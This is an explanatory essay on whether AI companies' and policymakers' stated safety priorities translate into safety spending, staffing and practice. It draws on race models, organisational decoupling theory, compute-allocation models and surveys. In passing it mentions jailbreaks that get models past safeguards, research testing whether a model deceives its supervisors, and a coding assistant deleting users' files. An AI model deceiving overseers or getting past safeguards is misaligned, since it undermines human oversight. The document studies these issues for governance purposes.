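# Whether stated priorities on AI safety lead to spending, staffing and safety practice

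## What counts as a stated priority and what counts as investment

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems act in ways their developers did not intend. Companies, governments and researchers often describe it as one of their highest priorities. Checking whether they act accordingly requires comparing their stated priorities with their safety investment and safety practice. A stated priority is what an institution or person says matters most. Safety investment is the money, staff time and computing power that go into making AI systems safer. Safety practice is what an institution does about safety, such as testing a model, publishing the results or delaying a release.

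Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a frontier AI company, meaning one that develops the most capable general-purpose models. It is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter, so its stated priority is part of a legal document. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, gives that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" so that humanity benefits in the long run. The directors must balance this purpose against the financial interests of stockholders and the interests of other people affected by the company's conduct. On its web page *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic describes this as legal latitude for the board, but the duty to balance these interests doesn't specify how much to invest in safety. A board could claim to have met it by giving safety 2 percent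 of the company's resources or 40 percent, so readers need to know the actual share to judge how much priority the purpose receives.

In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), its president, Daniela Amodei, wrote that nobody should take the company's progress "on faith", and promised a public account every year. The company assesses itself under five headings. Two concern safety: solving its technical problems, and making it a universal practice backed by law. The other three cover democracy and global stability, prosperity, and the sharing of benefits. "Responsible development" evidently includes more than safety, and some of it belongs to a different field.

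### Safety and ethics

AI safety and AI ethics both study harm from AI, but they developed separately and focus on different problems. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) dates the formation of both fields to the mid-2010s. Safety research began with alignment, the problem of making an AI system behave as people intend, and drew on philosophical writing about machines that could threaten human existence. Ethics research came out of older studies of how algorithms affect society, and gained momentum when systems already in use caused visible harm. Its main concerns are fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability. A safety researcher might test whether a model will deceive its supervisors, while an ethics researcher might test whether a hiring tool turns away qualified women.

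The two fields overlap. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, classified 3,555 papers, about half from each field, by the risks and remedies they covered. Racial disparity and the lack of recourse against automated decisions came up almost only in the ethics papers, while catastrophic risk and hidden "backdoor" attacks came up almost only in the safety papers. Researchers in both fields studied faulty benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use, how to explain what models do, and how a system can learn human values. Their aims differed even on these shared topics. On governance, for instance, ethics researchers mostly wanted to establish who is liable, while safety researchers wanted systems that stay reliable.

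Few researchers work on both AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences and found terms from both fields in only 9.5 percent of them. Among authors with at least two papers, 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh place 95.4 percent of the papers they studied in a class they call disengagement, but this is weaker evidence of a rift, because the class includes papers on narrow technical faults that gave no occasion to discuss the other field.

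Because the two communities are separate, a company can pay for bias audits, truthfully report that it spends on "responsible AI", and employ nobody who studies how people might lose control of an AI system. It could equally fund that research and do no work on bias. The two communities also compete for funds. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument", common among critics of safety research, that attention to unlikely catastrophes draws talent and funding away from helping people AI is already harming.

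### Forms of statement

The easiest way to state a priority is to answer a survey. Respondents give nothing up by rating safety "very important", and they can rate everything else just as highly. Careful researchers therefore ask separately about what respondents do. Bo and colleagues did this for one narrow topic, research with human participants, by asking 93 safety and ethics researchers how useful they found such methods and how often they used them. The respondents broadly agreed that the work was valuable, but many did little of it, citing a lack of time, funding and participants, among other obstacles. Both the ratings and the accounts of practice were self-reported, however, and a survey alone cannot verify them.

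A published principle, such as the purpose stated in Anthropic's charter, is more public, lasts longer and may carry legal weight. But it is hard to violate, because hardly any budget would plainly contradict it.

A commitment with an amount or a date is useful as evidence because it can fail. The best-known commitment with an amount is OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give safety research 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists one with a date. On February 19, 2026, the company set a goal of building, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding "jailbreaks" (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) in the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outside participants in the company's reward programme combined. Anthropic reported the goal complete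 as of October 6, 2026. Outsiders can check the dates and the criterion, but Anthropic made the comparison itself.

### Forms of follow-through

Spending is the hardest kind of investment to observe, because company accounts seldom have a line for safety. When the research group Epoch AI broke down spending at the AI companies Anthropic, Minimax and Z.ai, it used four categories: computing power for research and development, other computing power, staff, and everything else. For Anthropic, it relied on press reports and could not separate out staff costs. Even with full access to the accounts, it would be hard to decide how much spending to count as safety, since one engineer's salary may pay for making a model both more capable and less willing to help a criminal.

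Compute, the computing power that companies use to train, study and run AI models, is easier to count because it comes from physical chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites work showing that cloud providers can tell whether a job trains a model or serves customers. It is much harder to tell whether a training job is safety research or capability research, which makes models more powerful, and honest safety research sometimes advances both. So far outsiders mostly depend on what companies choose to release. For example, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute in one week, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans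 to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants every frontier company to publish regular reports that third-party auditors verify. Without an audit, a company could use unmonitored chips for work it does not want to report.

There is more public evidence about staffing, such as job titles, author lists and team pages, but it is hard to decide who counts as safety staff. Anthropic's *Research* page lists teams for alignment, interpretability (the study of how models work internally), "frontier red team" testing, societal impacts, economics, engineering and science. Nearly everyone would count the alignment team. The red team tests what models can do, which informs safety decisions but is not research into making models safe, and the societal impacts team's work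 is closer to ethics. A headcount also doesn't show how much compute each team gets.

Practice is often the most visible, since anyone can see whether a company published a test report before a release. Comparing two companies' reports is harder, because both companies may report that a model passed its safety tests even though one set a much lower standard for passing. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that developers decide what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. The European Union's AI Office has had the power to demand documents and run its own evaluations since August 2026, but it still works partly with definitions that the companies supply.

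### The safety share

To compare institutions of different sizes, or one institution over several years, researchers divide:

safety share = S / T

Here S is safety investment and T is a stated total, such as all research staff or all research compute. Both depend on what one chooses to count. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks trends in AI research, found no widely accepted standard for what counts as AI safety research and had to write its own.

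A hypothetical company has 2,500 employees, including 1,000 research staff. Forty of the researchers do alignment research, 60 test models for dangerous abilities, and 100 build product safeguards, such as filters that block harmful requests.

| Who counts as safety staff | S | Share of research staff | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research only | 40 | 4% | 1.6% |
| Alignment and testing | 100 | 10% | 4% |
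| Alignment, testing and safeguards | 200 | 20% | 8% |

A critic could say 1.6 percent and the company's press office 20 percent, and both would be accurate. Each choice of S is defensible. Alignment research is the work least likely to happen for commercial reasons, so the narrowest count comes closest to showing what the company does purely for safety. The case for counting safeguards is that they protect people, though a company might build them anyway to keep its customers and avoid lawsuits. Gan's companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a middle definition, counting alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation, which would give 10 percent here.

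The same is true of compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a hypothetical disclosure in which 64 percent of a company's compute goes to capability research, 4 percent to other research (chiefly safety), 4 percent to classifiers that screen for misuse and 19 percent to customers, with 7 percent idle. Safety research is 4 percent of all compute but about 6 percent of research compute. If the classifiers count as safety work and are included in both S and T, the second figure rises to 11 percent. In the paper's proposed reallocation, capability research falls to 19 percent of all compute and other research rises to 11 percent. The safety share of research compute rises sixfold, from 6 to 37 percent, although the compute for safety research less than triples. Most of the remaining increase comes from the drop in total research compute.

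Adding ethics to S can matter as much. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 conference papers. Papers with only safety terms make up 2.8 percent of these, while safety, ethics and mixed papers together make up 6.3 percent.

Counting errors can also make the safety share too large or too small. Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, estimated the share from what three companies publish. One reader replied that the count had missed a separate Anthropic site for alignment posts, which makes S too small. Another objected that the companies publish little of their work on making frontier models more capable, which makes T too small and so the share too large. A company with something to gain can also relabel capability work as safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, expect this and propose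 counting doubtful cases as capability work. Their rule would leave out some real safety research, which they accept in exchange for a definition that is harder to game.

A company's safety budget can rise while its share of the total falls. If a company spends $50 million of a $500 million research budget on safety one year and $100 million of $2 billion a few years later, its safety budget has doubled but its safety share has fallen from 10 percent to 5. This happens whenever safety spending grows by a smaller percentage than the total, and in AI the total grows very fast. Gan models a company whose compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share provides twice as much compute after half a year. If the company doubled its safety compute only once a year, the share would fall to 2.5 percent after one year and 1.25 percent after two, even though the company could truthfully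 announce record spending on safety throughout.

The share of resources devoted to safety is the better measure of priority, because it shows what the institution was willing to withhold from other uses. The amount may matter more for protection, because testing one model for one dangerous ability need not cost more when the company grows. But new capabilities may bring new problems as fast as the total grows. In Gan's model, safety learning depends on the share of compute rather than the amount, but this is an assumption that nobody has measured.

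### Whether the statement made the difference

If an institution declares safety a priority and has a high safety share, the declaration may still have changed nothing. People who already care about safety tend both to write such declarations and to hire safety researchers, and they might have hired the researchers without making a declaration.

For a stated priority to count as the cause of an investment, the investment must at least come after the statement and depart from the earlier trend. A company that added ten safety researchers a year before its pledge and ten a year afterwards shows no such departure. Anthropic's jailbreak-finding goal meets the timing condition, since the company reported the result almost eight months after setting the goal. It is less clear whether the work departed from the earlier trend, because the company wrote at the outset that it already had a technical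 path in mind, and it may have listed something it was going to build anyway.

The last requirement is a comparison with similar institutions that made no such statement, because a new law or a public scare can raise safety spending everywhere at once. Suppose companies A and B each normally add ten safety researchers a year. A makes a pledge and adds 30 the next year, 20 above its trend. B makes no pledge and adds 25, which is 15 above its trend. The pledge would account for about five of A's extra hires, but only if nothing else affected the two companies differently that year.

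Anthropic's charter does badly on these tests, though its wording is not the reason. Willison (2026) reviewed the incorporation documents that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the State of Delaware and found that the earliest, from 2021, already commits the company to develop advanced AI responsibly. Later versions changed only the ending, from the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" to humanity's long-term benefit. The statement is about as old as the company, so there is no earlier trend to compare against. The remaining test is to compare Anthropic with other developers, but they differ from it in their founders, investors and products as well as in their charters.

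## Why a sincere priority might not change a budget

A company that declares safety a priority but doesn't change its budget may not have meant what it said. Economists and sociologists have also described explanations that don't require insincerity, such as pressure from rivals and the ordinary habits of large organisations. Other theories predict no gap between stated priorities and spending, on the ground that safety pays for itself.

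### Competition

Suppose two companies share a market worth 100, and each must choose between developing cautiously and cutting safety to go faster. At equal speed they earn 50 each. If only one cuts safety, it takes 80 and leaves its rival 20. Each company that cuts safety also adds 20 percentage points to the probability of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Multiplying earnings by the probability of avoiding catastrophe gives the expected payoffs:

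| | B is cautious | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | A 50, B 50 | A 16, B 64 |
| A cuts safety | A 64, B 16 | A 30, B 30 |

Both companies would rather both be cautious than both race. But each gains 14 by cutting safety, whatever the other does, so both cut safety and end up with 30. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A company that cares about the public may still cut safety. Suppose each company counts the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else as a loss of 60 to itself, which is more than it would earn from half the market. Cutting safety makes that loss 20 percentage points more likely, an expected loss of 12, which is still less than the gain of 14. A company would choose not to cut safety only if it counted the harm as a loss of more than 70.

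A sincere priority on safety might not change a company's budget if one careless company could create all of the danger by itself. A company that expected its rival to cut safety would face the same risk whatever it did, so the size of the harm would not affect its decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses this idea to model the race to artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks). In the model, players race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is".

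The dilemma depends on the numbers. If each careless company added 40 points of risk instead of 20, cutting safety would yield 48 against a cautious rival, while staying cautious would yield 50. Against a careless rival, the figures would be 10 and 12. Self-interest alone would then favour caution. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma on related grounds, arguing that racing has smaller benefits than its supporters think and makes opponents more likely to race too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh find that, without government intervention, two profit-maximising firms can race permanently if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. A company's estimate of the danger may therefore matter as much as how much it cares about safety.

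An older paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), contains the best-known race model, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. No team wants a disaster, which each values at 0, compared with 1 for its own success and 1 − *e* for a rival's, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

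If nobody knows how capable any team is, each team weighs two effects of lowering its safety slightly. Its chance of winning goes up by 1/µ for each unit of safety it gives up, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. On the other hand, it may ruin a victory it would have had anyway, and it has a 1/*n* chance of such a victory. The effects balance when

s = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and maximum enmity (*e* = 1), each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. Halving the enmity brings the risk down to zero for two teams and 60 percent for five.

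In the model, risk rises as teams know more about capabilities. With two hostile teams and µ = 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. This complicates the case for companies publishing more, although the model covers information about capabilities, not safety work.

The model has one prize and one round, and its numbers are illustrative. Later models add more economic detail. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during a "takeoff period", which runs from an AI model that can automate machine learning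 engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing companies complete this period in 18 months, while a common rule on research would lengthen it to 69 months. Making every company spend 25 percent of its compute on safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent, while the common rule lowers it to 4.1 percent. However, Gan's model takes the racing speed as given and sets the strength of the contest to match it.

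Some experimental evidence suggests that rivalry matters more than attitudes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who chose repeatedly between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. Unsafe choices paid more and moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1, but raised that player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. They predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful and that attitudes to risk would predict choices, but the data supported neither prediction. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so and when they were falling behind. The effect of falling behind is less certain, because it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. Players risked only their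 own winnings, so the experiment cannot show how people behave when a disaster would hit everyone.

### Decoupling

A company without serious rivals could still fail to act on its policy. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many policies, departments and programmes because society expects a responsible organisation to have them. Having them brings legitimacy, and with it money and support, whether or not they improve the work. One of their examples is safety programmes, which organisations adopt once laws and public opinion have made them normal.

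Such programmes often conflict with efficient daily work, and strict enforcement would expose the conflict. So the organisation lets its practice diverge from its formal policy, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers leave the work to professionals without checking it closely, goals become vague, and inspections become ceremonial. In their example, hospitals aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore data on cure rates. Meyer and Rowan do not consider this fraud. People inside and outside the organisation assume that everyone is acting in good faith, and employees often work hard behind the scenes to make things work.

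Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished two kinds of gap. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation does not carry out its policy. For example, an AI company might promise to test every model before release and then release one untested. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation carries out its policy, but the policy does not achieve its purpose. The company might run every test it promised, but the tests cannot detect the ability that would make the model dangerous.

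Bromley and Powell think means–ends decoupling is now the more common kind, because demands for transparency have made it embarrassing for organisations to ignore their own policies. They expect it where results are hard to measure and where people inside the organisation champion an outside cause, and AI safety fits both conditions. The consequences of this decoupling include more complicated internal structures, constant reform and resources diverted from main goals. A safety budget could therefore grow for years without making any model safer. A company can also close a gap between policy and practice by changing the policy. Some have done this by weakening their pause commitments, which are promises to stop developing or releasing a model if they cannot keep its risks below a stated level.

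The clearest quantitative evidence comes from outside AI. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) examined whether large American companies carried out their announced plans to buy back their own shares, using data from six years in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A plan names a number of shares but no date, so a company can adopt one and buy few shares or none. Companies were more likely to leave their plans unfulfilled when the chief executive had power over the board, and when influential people at the company knew from experience or from contacts at other companies that they could. A share buyback is much easier to verify than a safety programme, so if anything AI companies have more room to announce a policy without carrying it out.

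For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom did ethics work at technology companies. Colleagues were generally friendly to the ethics staff. One interviewee, Kate, described engineers saying "I'm happy to help you". But leaders gave the ethics staff little authority and few resources, and issues that might have delayed a product launch tended to go unaddressed. Companies rewarded employees for meeting numerical targets, but the results of ethics work could rarely be measured that way. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that the work depended on. The researchers had approached more than 150 people, and many refused, often because of confidentiality agreements. The interviews show how practice can diverge from stated priorities even among well-meaning people, but not how common this is.

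### Cheap and costly statements

Investors on average welcomed announcements of share buyback plans before anyone knew which companies would follow through. AI companies can earn goodwill from safety statements in the same way, and outsiders can learn very little about which companies are sincere from statements that require them to give up nothing.

*Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) describes the economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of what makes a signal informative. In that theory, a degree can impress an employer even if the graduate never uses the subject, because someone without the ability to finish the degree could not fake having one.

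Suppose half of all AI companies are serious about safety, meaning they would put it first even at a financial cost, and a reputation for safety is worth 10 to any company. Publishing a principle is free, so every company publishes one, and a reader still has only a 50 percent chance of picking out a serious company. Now suppose companies can let an outside auditor inspect their safety work. An audit costs a serious company 4, because it already does most of what the auditor wants to see, but would cost any other company 15. Only serious companies gain from an audit, so accepting one identifies them. Audits are informative only because of this difference in cost. If they cost every company 4, every company would accept one and readers would again be unable to tell which were serious.

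Spending pledges fall between these cases. A pledge costs little to announce and much more to keep, so it becomes informative only once outsiders can check the spending. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) warns that AI work is often too complex for outsiders to judge whether a commitment is credible. It recommends also looking at what organisations reveal in the normal course of business and whether they allow audits.

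### Where extra safety compute comes from

A sincere company with no rivals would still have to take resources for safety from something else. Gan examined this choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, using a model of one company during a takeoff period. The company divides its compute three ways:

capability research + safety research + customers = 100%

Gan starts with 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Safety research builds up knowledge, and knowledge reduces the hazard, the chance per month of losing control of AI:

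hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × exp(−knowledge)

Here *h* is the monthly danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and *k* is the danger of each step to a more capable one. The total hazard over the takeoff period is *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*). Additional safety compute has diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth, partly because Gan assumes that half of the original learning needs no dedicated compute.

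The extra compute can come from customers, who then get less service while new models arrive on schedule, or from capability research, which delays the end of the takeoff period by about 0.11 months for each percentage point taken. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up but prolongs exposure to each dangerous model. On balance, compute taken from capability research reduces the hazard 25 percent more than the same amount taken from customers.

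It can still be the more expensive source, because customers lose from delay as well. They wait longer for better models, and also for the compute that becomes free when capability research is finished. Gan therefore compares how much hazard each source removes per unit of lost customer service:

| Customers' share of compute after the takeoff period | Taken from customers | Taken from capability research | Cheaper source |
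|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (they can use all the freed compute) | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 45% (they can use none of it) | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5 percent. It changes with the size of the sacrifice because each further cut hurts customers more as their share shrinks. Once customers lose more than about 30 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, drawing on capability research does less harm than cutting customer services in both rows.

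Capability research is also a better source of extra safety compute whenever it already takes more than 64 percent of compute, because cutting it by one point then causes less delay. Gan calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 73 percent for everything else. On those figures, the model implies that extra safety compute should come from capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

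Anthropic itself may value its compute differently. It reports that demand has historically exceeded its capacity and that its strategy puts frontier research first. Gan infers that it turns away paying customers to keep compute in research. If so, following the model would mean taking compute from research, the activity the company protects most. Safety could rank high in the company's principles and still not outrank research when managers allocate compute.

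The benefits are large in Gan's model. Customers give up 11.5 percent of their services over the takeoff period, and the freed compute is spent early, so that safety gets more than a third of the total at the start. This cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger starts lower. Spreading the same sacrifice evenly would raise safety's share to 14.8 percent throughout but cut the probability only from 75 to about 58 percent.

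These figures follow from assumptions, not measurements. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would reduce the 75 percent to 40 percent, and assumed that the danger ends with the takeoff period. In a variant where the danger continues, a fixed rule with the same sacrifice leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99 percent. The model is more useful for showing what the choice of source depends on than for predicting how much safety a company would get.

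### When safety pays

A company may invest in safety without any pledge if doing so helps it make money, which could happen if customers reject careless developers. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which careless developers may be found out, after which nobody adopts their products. In the two-company game, a company that cuts safety against a cautious rival expects a payoff of 64. A 22 percent chance of being found out would reduce this to just under 50, making caution the better choice.

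Some safety work also makes products better. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the Armstrong model on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argued that development teams need at least some safety for their systems to work in the real world. A coding assistant that deletes its users' files will not sell well, so research that prevents this counts as both safety work and product development.

*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, and that several other safety researchers resigned from leading companies that year, complaining that commercial deadlines were taking precedence. These companies evidently lost people they had wanted to employ because they neglected safety, but the threat of losing them had not been enough to make the companies resolve the complaints.

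The threat of lawsuits, and legal duties generally, can also make neglect expensive. Mills notes that optimists about safe AI, including President Trump, point to civil or criminal liability for unsafe products. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so liability deters it less from a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophic risks. Insurers, who do not have to choose between safety research and faster products, could refuse to cover a company that lacked minimum protections.

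These incentives work best when the person harmed is a customer, an employee or someone able to sue. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many potential harms fall on third parties, such as people whose likeness appears in fake intimate images. The report also warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less careful competitors. Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to fix faults that users notice, but a weak one to prevent rare disasters or harm to people who never bought the product.

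### What each account predicts

| Account | What observers should see |
|---|---|
| Competition | The safety share falls when a rival catches up or a new one enters the market, and recovers when a rule binds everyone |
| Policy–practice decoupling | Money and staff do not change after an announcement, even at a company far ahead of its rivals; the gap is wider where the chief executive dominates the board |
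| Means–ends decoupling | Safety budgets, teams and documents grow, but independent tests find no improvement in the models |
| Costless statements | Companies with good and bad safety records publish similar principles, but differ in whether they accept audits, amounts and deadlines |
| Safety pays | Spending follows customer demand, lawsuits and the market for researchers, with or without a pledge, and goes mostly to faults that users notice |

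Competition, policy–practice decoupling and insincerity all predict that the safety share of a budget will stay flat after a pledge, so a flat share does little to distinguish between them. Changes in competition are more informative. If safety spending falls across the board when a strong new rival appears, that supports the race models. The commercial account predicts that companies would instead spend more on safety to win customers. Both could be right about different kinds of work if companies add filters and reliability checks while cutting research on losing control of AI. A total for safety spending would hide that shift, so testing these theories requires separate figures for safety work that customers pay for and safety work that mainly protects everyone else.

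## How researchers and policymakers rank safety in surveys

Most surveys of AI researchers and politicians ask people to rate safety by itself, so they can rate it highly without giving up anything else. A few make them choose between safety and another goal, such as faster progress, and hardly any ask them to divide a fixed budget.

### AI researchers

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research organisation that focuses on threats to humanity's survival, emailed people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 and offered a $50 reward for taking its survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses, or 15 percent of the working addresses. Of the 1,329 respondents who were asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", 70 percent answered "more" or "much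 more".

That share was 47 percent in 2016. It had already reached 68 percent in the survey of machine learning researchers reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), so most of the increase came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the combined forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. The share wanting more safety research hardly rose over the same period, although some respondents may have moved from "more" to "much more". AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and Grace wrote in July 2025 that its results "should be out soon" (reply to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, 2025).

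The answer "more" doesn't specify an amount, so a respondent who thought safety got 1 percent of research effort and wanted 2 percent would give the same answer as one who wanted 30 percent. The result is also uncertain because 85 percent of the people invited didn't reply. The true share of invitees wanting more safety research would be 10.5 percent if none of them wanted it and 95.5 percent if all of them did, though neither extreme is likely. The team kept its invitations vague to avoid attracting people with strong views, and found no large response bias where it checked.

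Two other questions in the same survey come closer to forcing a choice. Respondents read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable system would follow its instructions literally, even where they fail to capture what people want. This is a version of the alignment problem. Some 54 percent called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. Yet respondents, including many who rated the problem highly, did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. They may have thought it too hard, since 57 percent rated it harder than other problems, or too early to start on.

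Grace and colleagues also asked what speed of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35 percent chose slower progress, 38 percent faster progress and 27 percent the current speed. The question told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so fear of losing a race cannot explain why more respondents didn't choose slower progress.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as forecasters and asking them to estimate the probability of extinction. Their team at University College London emailed 99,516 authors of AI-related papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Their reported response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the survey, but only about 5.3 percent of those invited finished it.

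O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and received 3,718 written answers. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and jobs (7.1 percent). Alignment and control accounted for 4.0 percent and existential risk for 3.4 percent. They present the existential risk figure as a corrective to the attention that long-term, speculative risks receive in AI safety.

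The small share of people who put safety first is weaker evidence of low concern about safety than it looks. Malicious use is also a safety problem, and adding it to alignment, existential risk and general fears about safety brings the total to as much as 19.6 percent. The true figure may be lower because the team could put one answer in up to three categories. A small share of first choices is also consistent with the 70 percent in the AI Impacts survey who wanted more safety research. Someone who worries most about misinformation can still want more of that research, especially as AI Impacts defined it broadly enough to include policy research on maximising AI's public benefits.

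Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) inevitable, 5 percent also named existential risk or alignment as a worry, compared with 1 percent of those who did not think it inevitable. The respondents answered more than two years ago, and rapid progress since may have changed their expectations. Most of them (77 percent) worked in universities or research organisations, so the results are little evidence of what staff at frontier AI companies think.

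A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, offered a more direct choice. It collected feedback from 475 researchers, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). As O’Donovan and colleagues quote the results, 77 percent gave priority to designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile", and 23 percent to pursuing AGI directly. But hardly anyone would argue for an unacceptable level of risk. Respondents may also have given up little by choosing the safer option, since 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

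In other studies, experts set priorities within safety. In *Expert Survey* (2025), experts rated 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security by importance and by how likely work on them is to succeed. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, had 272 experts prioritise AI risks in a Delphi study, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. Such studies can help a funder divide a safety budget but not decide how large it should be.

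### Legislators and officials

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey emailed to 7,355 American state legislators in December 2021, in which 129 offices in 44 states took part. Of these, 96 percent supported the careful management of AI. When made to choose between two views, 73 percent chose the view that AI's social and ethical risks are "a major concern" that innovators should take more seriously, over the view that its benefits for innovation are "tremendous" and its risks not too difficult to address. But only 45 percent would support a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, which was the second most popular law on the list, after privacy legislation at 64 percent.

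Some of the drop from 96 to 45 percent may reflect objections to that particular law rather than a reluctance to pay for safety. Answers to a question about government resources show more clearly that people with similar levels of concern can differ in their support for acting on it. Democrats and Republicans were almost equally concerned about social and ethical risks, at 76 and 70 percent, but Republicans were about 31 percentage points less supportive of expanding the government's capacity and expertise in AI.

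These figures are a rough guide at best, because the response rate was about 2 percent. The 96 percent is 124 of 7,355 offices. The sample resembled the full population in gender and chamber but had more Republicans (65 percent, against 54 percent). Everyone answered before ChatGPT was released.

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed larger samples before and after that date, with 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent, and the increase was largest among Republicans. Over both years, 80 percent thought stricter data privacy rules would be beneficial, 76 percent favoured retraining opportunities and 72 percent favoured rules to ensure that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair". Safety came just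 behind retraining, but officials could support every policy on the list, so the order doesn't show which they would fund first. In addition, 57 percent thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52 percent didn't feel well enough informed to do so.

British surveys are smaller. The polling company YouGov questioned just over 100 members of Parliament (MPs) for Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) and found that 44 percent felt optimistic about AI and 23 percent felt they understood its implications. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* adds that 63 percent did not expect AI's impact to be fairly distributed across society. None of these results shows how MPs rank safety against other goals.

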